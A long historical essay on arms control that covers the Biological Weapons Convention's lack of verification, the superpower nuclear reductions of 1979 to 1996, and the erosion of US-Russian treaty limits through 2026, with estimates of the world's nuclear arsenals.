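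The United States was right that the protocol could not certify compliance, but hardly anyone had expected it to, and the American objections did not show that having no protocol was better. Declarations and visits would have forced a cheating government to maintain a consistent false story at many sites for years, and each visit would have produced findings to check a future defector's account against. Rissanen also points out that an inspection system would have given the United States a way to pursue its own accusations against Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

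### Accusations and meetings up to December 2026

The State Department (2025) concludes that Russia and North Korea both have offensive biological programmes, in violation of the convention. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to continuing renovations at an old military virology centre in Sergiyev Posad. It has concerns about Iran and China but does not accuse them of running active weapons programmes. It admits that it has difficulty telling whether Iran's research is permitted or prohibited.

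Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for these findings. American intelligence has also been badly wrong in both directions. It greatly underestimated the Soviet programme, and in 2002 it was confident that Iraq had a biological arsenal when Iraq had none. The finding on Russia is more credible than most because the old programme certainly existed and its military laboratories have never opened to outsiders. The treaty's 186 members may voluntarily exchange information each year, but only a little over 110 did so in 2024, and Russia says in its reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

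Russia has made accusations too. In 2022 it used the convention's complaint procedure for the first time, asking the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry now cites American documents that show work on plague, anthrax and other diseases there. Public health laboratories everywhere study such diseases, so this is not evidence of weapons, but the convention has no inspectors to settle the matter.

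In October 2026 a worker from a Russian plague research institute in Siberia died. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) notes that official accounts conflicted. Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reports that the department made a formal request. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Washington had received little information and had accused Moscow of neglecting its international health obligations. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia, and a death at an institute that studies it does not imply a weapons programme. But 47 years after Sverdlovsk, other governments still had to rely on what Moscow chose to tell them.

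President Trump unexpectedly reopened the question of verification in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, is much more sceptical. The speech came with no plan. At an event in Geneva that December, American officials suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. The senior official said AI might eventually support verification too, but did not explain how, and his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI.

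AI might well help analysts find suspicious patterns in publications, purchases and satellite pictures, and so choose which sites to visit. That would be useful, because the trilateral teams depended on defectors to tell them where to look. But AI cannot get inspectors into a closed laboratory, and a government that falsifies its records would be giving the system false data. Governments would also have to agree on who built and ran the system.

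A working group of the convention's members has been discussing compliance and other reforms since 2023. It failed to finish its work in December 2025, and the annual meeting that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August the group made progress on a scientific advisory mechanism but remained deeply divided over export controls, with five days of negotiation left. On 7 December, UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The next review conference is due in 2027. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid change is unlikely, and expect that any serious strengthening will need declarations, visits and inspections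 like those for chemical weapons, much as the 2001 draft proposed.

### What the ban achieved

Guterres credits the convention with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than fifty years. It did not prevent states from building the weapons. Besides the Soviet Union, half a dozen or more countries had decided to develop them by the end of the 1980s. The absence of biological war has other explanations, including the weapons' unpredictability and the threat of nuclear retaliation.

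The ban still changed how governments behaved. No state now openly defends having biological weapons. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme even from most of its own officials, so it could not use the weapons to threaten or deter anyone. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their demands in 1990. Without it, Gorbachev could have replied that the programme was lawful and none of their business.

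Western funding gave outsiders more access to the Soviet programme's sites than the treaty did. In the 1990s American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and gained regular access to them as a result. Leitenberg thinks these sites went on to do legitimate work, and that virtually no weapons or expertise from the Soviet programme spread to other countries. This approach worked because the institutes were short of money and their government was weak. The defence ministry's three main biological laboratories never needed foreign help badly enough to accept visitors, and they remain closed to outsiders.

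## The end of the Cold War and the reduction of nuclear arsenals, 1979 to 1996

Relations between the superpowers kept getting worse after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe, and NATO had decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles there. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space. The United States began deploying the Pershings and cruise missiles late that year. Hermann writes in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that the Pershings could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to launch early in a crisis. Soviet negotiators walked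 out of the arms talks in autumn 1983, two months after a Soviet warning system had falsely reported an American attack.

### Gorbachev's offer and the Reykjavik summit

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Under the plan, which von Hippel (2026) describes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the superpowers would begin by halving the weapons that could reach each other's territory, removing their medium-range missiles from Europe and ending nuclear tests. Documents at the National Security Archive show that the head of the American arms control agency called the plan "largely propaganda", a natural reaction because Soviet governments had been proposing to ban the bomb since Gromyko's draft of 1946. But Reagan, unlike most of his advisers, also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

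Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) collects documents showing that American officials badly misjudged what was coming. One White House expert expected Gorbachev to be coy. State Department officials assumed in their briefing book that the best likely result was a limit somewhere between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads. Gorbachev had told his team to aim for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe if both countries promised to stay for ten years in the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

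By the last session, the Americans were offering to eliminate all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. Gorbachev wanted to include bombers, in which the United States was stronger. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, a Soviet record, Reagan then asked whether they meant to eliminate every nuclear device, including bombs and battlefield weapons. Gorbachev said they could list them all, and Secretary of State George Shultz told them to do it.

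Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on missile defence. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI tests to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan would promise only to respect the ABM Treaty, which the two governments interpreted differently. He compared SDI to keeping a gas mask after a ban on gas, and Gorbachev replied that he had heard about the gas masks "probably ten times already". Reagan asked him to drop the laboratory limit as a personal favour, because critics would otherwise say Reagan had broken his word to the public. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed.

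Each man's argument was sound for a different stage of disarmament. If each side had only 50 single-warhead missiles left, the hundred interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed would be enough to fire two at each missile. If each interceptor had an 80 percent chance of hitting, only about two missiles would get through. A country with a working defence might therefore gain a decisive advantage in the last years before abolition, as Gorbachev feared. Once both sides had no missiles, the same defence would threaten nobody and would protect each of them against a cheat who had hidden a few.

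Near the end, Gorbachev stopped insisting that tests be confined to the laboratory and said he would sign at once if Reagan agreed not to test in space. By 30 October the Soviet leadership had settled on roughly this position, which allowed tests in the air and at sites on the ground. Gorbachev still refused tests in space, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they describe this as largely accepting Reagan's formula.

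A compromise on testing probably would not have abolished nuclear weapons. In the final session neither leader mentioned how to check that the other had destroyed its warheads, or what to do about British, French and Chinese ones. The American Joint Chiefs soon warned that giving up even just ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional forces. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, had told the American negotiators that their plan needed "an exceptional level of trust", which neither government had. But each now knew how much the other might give up, and both soon returned to the proposals that did not depend on missile defence.

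### Inspectors at the factory gate

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle the issue of medium-range missiles separately from SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

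In 1963, Khrushchev had refused to allow even one inspection a year. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors also counted the missiles at the start and watched their destruction. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet crews crushed the front sections of the last two SS-20s in May 1991 and blew up the missiles in front of American inspectors and television reporters. Over thirteen years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

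Up to 30 American inspectors also stayed permanently at the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the factory had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked very similar from the outside. Analysts could not reliably tell the two apart in satellite images. Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing plant in Utah.

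Both governments limited what they would show each other. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect anywhere at any time. When Soviet negotiators began to agree, American agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right, and the United States settled for inspecting declared sites. Each side could also keep the nuclear parts of its warheads, which were the hardest items to count and contained the most sensitive secrets.

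The missiles they destroyed could have carried about 4,000 warheads, less than 7 percent of the two arsenals. But the treaty removed the weapons most likely to make one side fire in haste. Hermann thinks it clearly helped crisis stability, meaning each side's confidence that the other will have no reason to strike first even in a crisis. He also warns that other changes, including new missiles and more elaborate alert procedures, might have made war in a crisis more likely than before.

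Gorbachev also stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, resumed them after 1986, and stopped them again in October 1991. In July 1986, during the first pause, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist advising Gorbachev, let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors around the test site in Kazakhstan. In September 1992 Congress ended American tests except for a few, which President Clinton later decided were unnecessary. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, though it has never come into force.

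### What START I counted

Talks on long-range weapons began in 1982 but did not produce a treaty until 31 July 1991. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* sets out the counting rules, which favoured bombers. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. An American bomber with 20 long-range cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads. The real totals could therefore be well above 6,000, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) put them at about 8,500 on each side.

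The treaty counted bomber weapons at a discount because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack. It was much stricter about the Soviet SS-18, a very large missile with ten warheads, and cut the number from 308 to 154. With two warheads aimed at each American silo, the SS-18 force could now cover 770 silos instead of 1,540.

Under START I, the United States and Russia exchanged full data on their forces every six months, stopped encrypting the radio signals from missile tests, and allowed short-notice inspections. But the Federation of American Scientists' *20th Anniversary of START* notes that the treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads. It came into force only in December 1994 because the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, had dissolved.

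### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

In August 1991 Communist officials opposed to Gorbachev's reforms held him prisoner for three days, and foreign governments could not be sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. They worried especially about tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range shells, mines, bombs and missiles meant for battle, because these were spread across many Soviet republics and were easier to steal than long-range missiles. The worry was realistic, since the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, had tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

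On 27 September President George H. W. Bush phoned Gorbachev and then went on television to announce large American withdrawals. Gorbachev responded eight days later by announcing Soviet withdrawals.

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons of ground forces | Bring home those based abroad and destroy the whole stock | Destroy all nuclear shells, mines and tactical missile warheads |
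| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove them in normal times, destroying some and storing others | Remove them and put them in central storage |
| Warheads for air defence missiles | No new pledge | Separate them from the missiles, store them and destroy some |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Reduce the stock but keep hundreds in Europe | Halve the stock, as President Yeltsin promised in January 1992 |

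The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and the destruction in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Bush also took American bombers off alert. In December 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to send all the tactical weapons on their soil to Russia by July 1992, and all three did.

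Bush could act without a treaty because, like Nixon with biological weapons in 1969, he was giving up weapons his country no longer wanted. After German reunification, most American nuclear shells and short-range missiles in Germany could hit only Germany or new democracies to the east. The United States would have lost very little if Gorbachev had done nothing in return. Gorbachev's government agreed partly because it also feared losing control of the weapons and needed to save money.

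A treaty would also have taken too long. START I had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union lasted less than three months after Bush's speech. Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding agreement with inspections, but Sokov and Potter write that the United States was not prepared to negotiate one. Bush could reasonably put speed first in September, but it is harder to see why his administration did not pursue such an agreement with Yeltsin afterwards, when Russia was weak and friendly.

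Because the promises had no agreed text, the two sides later disagreed about what they meant. American officials took "central storage" to mean depots far from the bases where the weapons might return to service, while Russian officials meant any depot under the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. The number of weapons removed is also uncertain, because neither president gave a starting number. Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* says perhaps 17,000. Even the lower figure is larger than the reduction under any treaty.

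### Nuclear weapons in four countries

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, 3,429 of its long-range warheads were outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Most were in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, with fewer than a hundred in Belarus. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, said that even if Moscow kept control of 99 percent of its whole stockpile, as many as 250 warheads might go missing.

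On 12 December Bush signed a law, sponsored by the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that provided $400 million in its first year. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure containers and rail cars for warheads, equipment to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and better fences and record-keeping for nuclear material. It also helped to pay weapons scientists for civilian work.

The Soviet system had protected its nuclear material mainly by watching people. The secret police controlled who could enter and leave the closed cities, so the buildings often had poor locks and alarms. This surveillance weakened just as the staff became poor. In July 1993 the atomic energy minister told Yeltsin that workers at Russia's two main weapons laboratories had not received their pay for the month. Two years later a Russian parliamentarian wrote that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation".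 Thieves stole some bomb material, and in December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

No government has confirmed the loss of a complete warhead, and the National Security Archive gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit. The programme deserves less credit for the riskiest period, because the tactical weapons were back in Russia within seven months of the law, before Washington had spent much of the money. Soviet and then Russian officers did most of the work of moving them. American help mattered more afterwards, when the buildings still needed guarding and the Russian government could barely pay the guards. In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence suspected that the Americans wanted to list all Russian nuclear weapons and take control of them, but still thought useful agreements were possible.

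In May 1992, in a protocol signed in Lisbon, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine accepted START I and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan caused little difficulty. Ukraine wanted security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads, and some of its politicians wanted to keep the weapons. Yeltsin told the American secretary of state that Russia was considering secretly replacing a small part during maintenance so that the missiles would not work.

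The warheads in Ukraine were also ageing. In a 1994 assessment, a Russian analyst put their safe life at twelve years and noted that some were close to that age. He suggested that Russia stop asking for them, since Ukraine would soon be paying Russia to take them away. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ukraine did lack a plant that could remake warheads. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for reactor fuel, money and the security assurances that became the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

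### Fewer warheads and less reason to use them

The two superpowers had about 60,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Moscow has never published comparable figures. Cheney guessed in 1991 that the Soviet stock was between 25,000 and 30,000. Estimates for Russia in the mid-1990s differ by thousands, partly because some include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement.

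The chance of war fell earlier than the number of warheads, and for different reasons. Communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet military alliance broke up in July 1991, the same month Bush and Gorbachev signed START I. By then the two governments seemed to have almost nothing left to fight over, though they still had tens of thousands of warheads. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* noted that one American Trident submarine could still destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities within half an hour.

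Most of the cuts therefore did little to limit the damage a war would cause. Some made war less likely by removing weapons that might have started one, such as the Pershing missiles, the nuclear shells near the front line and the bombers on alert. The risk of a launch by mistake probably fell less than the risk of a deliberate attack, since both countries kept many long-range missiles ready to fire within minutes. In January 1992 a commission of the National Academy of Sciences called the security effect of the Soviet collapse "almost irreversible". The Soviet Union did not return, but Russia still had the weapons and could quarrel with the West again.

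### Why Soviet policy changed

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise Soviet economic decline. Growth had slowed badly, the military took a far larger share of output than in the United States, and the country was cut off from the international production that was making its rivals richer. They argue that retreat was becoming the sensible policy, and that this is why many conservative officials and officers went along with it.

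Economic trouble explains why the Soviet Union needed to change something, but not why it chose to disarm. North Korea has for decades been much poorer than the Soviet Union was, and it has kept building nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was also in trouble in 1983, when Yuri Andropov's government walked out of arms control talks with the United States. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to abolish nuclear weapons, and in 1987 he agreed to destroy a thousand more missiles than the United States would. A more conventional leader might have cut spending on the army and kept the missiles, which cost less than the army did.

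Supporters of Reagan credit American pressure with ending the Cold War, especially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which they think confronted Moscow with a race it could not afford. The programme's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, has always felt that it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, tested this claim against the papers of a senior Soviet defence official. Soviet leaders approved large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons in July 1985, but many of the projects already existed. A commission under Velikhov had concluded that the Americans would probably not have even prototype beam weapons before about 2000, and Soviet designers found cheaper ways to get missiles past a defence. Podvig concludes that SDI seriously complicated arms control and did not hasten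 the end of the Cold War.

The record of Reykjavik supports Podvig, since disagreement over SDI prevented a deal there. Pressure worked better with the medium-range missiles. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles, and the INF Treaty was close to that offer. Gorbachev might have removed the SS-20s anyway, but the American deployment meant he could get something valuable in return, the removal of the Pershings.

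Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), stresses contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, which gave Soviet reformers technical arguments and gave Gorbachev a way to show that he would accept inspection. Power in Moscow was so concentrated that an adviser could change policy quickly by persuading one man. Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev told Gorbachev that he could answer SDI cheaply. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, said the same at a conference in February 1987, calling SDI "a Maginot Line in space" after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The night before, he had discussed SDI in his apartment with von Hippel and another American. The KGB recorded the conversation and had it translated for Gorbachev.

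Gorbachev separated the INF talks from SDI two weeks after that conference, but Sakharov's influence was probably smaller than the timing suggests, because the Soviet position had already softened in October. The scientists mattered mainly because Gorbachev wanted to hear their views. Economic decline probably would have forced some retreat under any leader, but Gorbachev's beliefs best explain why it came so early and included so many nuclear weapons.

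Little of this followed a plan. Gorbachev's programme of January 1986 came closest, and several of its early steps were complete or under way when he lost power in 1991. He had intended them to free money and attention for reforming the Soviet Union, but they ended up accompanying its collapse. Bush's officials improvised his withdrawals within weeks of the August coup. After years of preparing for a Soviet attack, governments had hardly prepared for a Soviet Union that could not pay the people guarding its bombs.

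## The loss of nuclear limits, 2002 to 2026

Since February 2026 no treaty has limited the size of the American or Russian nuclear arsenal. The two governments dropped the limits one at a time over 24 years, and each time the government that withdrew had a plausible reason. Both arsenals are still far smaller than in the 1980s. Whether the reductions of the 1990s brought a lasting end to the danger depends largely on how easily the two countries could reverse them and how much reason they have to do so.

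### Leaving the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

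A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the weapons that create the strongest incentive to strike first.

Over the next two decades the United States deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the ABM Treaty had allowed, and they could not have stopped a large Russian attack. Yet in 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia would probably have built some of them anyway, since Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile. But Russian planners also had reason to worry about what the United States might build later. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm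 peace research institute SIPRI, cites a cost estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the missile defence that the Trump administration is planning.

### The end of the INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither government had an agreed way to check the other's claim.

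President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined and had many missiles of the banned ranges. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that it would have prohibited. The American accusation was probably correct, and the other NATO governments accepted it. But leaving the treaty did not remove the Russian missile, and it freed Russia to build others openly. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles before the United States did, but dropped the promise in August 2025. It has since started building a base in Belarus for the Oreshnik, a medium-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired conventionally armed Oreshniks at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026.

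### Suspension and expiry of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. The treaty was due to run for ten years from 2011, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it permitted.

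Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the United States wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so it should not expect to inspect those bases. He also wanted future talks to cover British and French weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and soon stopped sharing its own data, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

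Putin's complaint about the bomber bases was partly a pretext, since he had started the war, but it was also a real case of the transparency-security trade-off.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told RIA Novosti that Washington simply wanted a free hand. The American position makes some sense, since a treaty with Russia alone would limit the United States while China kept building. But another year at the old limits would have done the United States very little harm, because China could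 not have caught up in that time.

### What has replaced the treaties

Almost nothing has replaced New START. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the US and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The six months ended in August without a new agreement. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

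On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated the declaration Reagan and Gorbachev first made in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The five official nuclear powers have had a regular forum for such discussions since 2010, without tangible results.

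China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement before the meeting. The omission was a small sign of movement, but it is weak evidence that China's position has changed.

Some of the older safety measures survive. Russia still has separate agreements with the United States and China to announce missile launches, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) lists a US-Chinese agreement only among the things the summit might have started.

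### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these estimates for January 2026:

| Country | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Retired but intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | +91 | 1,020 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 0 | 1,342 |
| China | 34 | 620 | +20 | none known |
| France | 280 | 290 | 0 | 80 |
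| Britain | 120 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 12 | 190 | +10 | none known |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 0 | none known |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 0 | none known |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | +10 | none known |
| Total | 4,012 | 9,745 | +131 | 2,442 |

Most of the Russian increase comes from a new assessment of old weapons. The world total, including retired warheads, fell by 54 during the year to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads slightly faster than other weapons entered service. The number of usable warheads is rising, and dismantlement is slowing.

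China's stockpile has grown from about 350 warheads in early 2022. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though many may be empty. Many expect it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of what either Russia or the United States has today. The change in how China handles its weapons may matter more than how many it has. It used to store all its warheads away from its missiles, which made a hasty launch almost impossible. According to the Pentagon, it is now developing the ability to launch on warning, with satellites that can alert a command centre within three to four minutes of detecting an incoming missile. That would protect Chinese missiles from a surprise attack, but it would also expose China to the kind of false alarms that Russia and the United States have faced for decades.

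### How quickly the cuts could be reversed

The United States has about 3,500 warheads for long-range weapons but keeps only about 1,670 on missiles or at bomber bases. Each of its 400 land-based missiles carries one warhead, although some could carry three. Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in reserve. If both countries loaded everything they have, their combined deployed long-range warheads would rise from about 3,470 to 6,100 without either building a new one. They could not reach that total soon, because some submarines are always under repair and refitting land-based missiles would probably take years. Loading more warheads onto bombers and the available submarines would be much quicker.

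The United States also stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons at a plant in Texas.

The 1991 withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons have lasted better, but they are weakening too. The United States now has about 200 such weapons and Russia about 1,800. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, which Kristensen and Korda call a direct violation of a 1992 pledge. Belarus, which gave up its last Soviet warheads in 1996, says it now has Russian ones. Satellite images show a depot with the kind of fences and garages expected at a warhead storage site, but there is no conclusive public evidence that warheads are inside.

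### Why three powers are harder to balance than two

Two rivals who each insist on matching the other can both be satisfied at any equal level, whether 1,000 warheads each or 100. If there are three, and each wants as many warheads as the other two combined in case they cooperate, all three can be satisfied only at zero. For example, if all three start with 1,000 and State A builds up to 2,000, State B faces 3,000 and builds up to that. State C then wants 5,000, and once C has them, A wants 8,000. Even if C is content with 1,000, A and B can't both be satisfied, because each would need 1,000 more than the other.

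The arms race stops if governments want to be able to retaliate rather than to match their rivals' arsenals. If a state needs 100 surviving warheads to deter each rival, the arrival of a third power raises its requirement from 100 to 200. Once it has 200 on submarines that nobody can find, it can ignore whatever its rivals add.

American planners have never been content with this, because they also aim at the other side's nuclear weapons. If China fills 300 more silos, the United States needs 600 more warheads to aim two at each. SIPRI reports that some Americans want to load reserve warheads for this reason. Russia could then object that it must match the increase, even though the increase was aimed at China. Russia also has to plan against more than one nuclear opponent, since Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

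A treaty among three unequal powers would also be hard to write. If all three accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could deploy many times more than it does now. If each froze its arsenal at its present size, China would have to accept permanent inferiority, as the Soviet Union thought it would under the Baruch Plan. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that when the Chinese are asked to stop building, they ask whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing". The cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 weapons, nearly three times as many as China, so it isn't an absurd opening position.

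### Threats, tests and the decision to launch

In January 2022 all five official nuclear powers endorsed the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (The White House, 2022), and added that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and put his nuclear forces on special alert. In September 2022, as his army was losing ground, he said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that this was not a bluff. In November 2024 Russia published a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

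These threats partly worked. NATO countries did not send troops to fight, and they hesitated for months over tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles. But they eventually supplied most of what they had held back, and Ukraine attacked targets inside Russia, including several nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century, but the restraint looks weaker than it did. Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 test ban treaty in 2023, saying it was matching the United States, which had never ratified. In 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. By November 2026 the United States had not carried out a full-scale test, though a senior official had not ruled one out. The United States accuses China of resuming testing,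 and officials from the two countries have discussed this quietly in 2026. A general return to testing would probably help China most, because it has carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

Governments have moved closer to agreeing on who should decide to launch nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use them, and Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement, and the Shenzhen declaration did not mention the subject. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing consensus but no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to it. A president could also keep the promise formally while approving an option that a computer selected, based on a warning that a computer interpreted. Kristensen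 and Korda assume that AI in nuclear forces is, for now, used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

### Whether the danger has returned

Those who think the danger has returned can point to a war in Europe involving a nuclear power, the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads still on high alert, and the lack of serious talks. Others think deterrence is working. In November 2022, during one of the worst periods of the war, *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) described it as functioning between the United States and Russia. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments took care to stop the fighting from spreading. The combined American and Russian arsenals, including retired warheads, are less than a fifth of their size in 1986.

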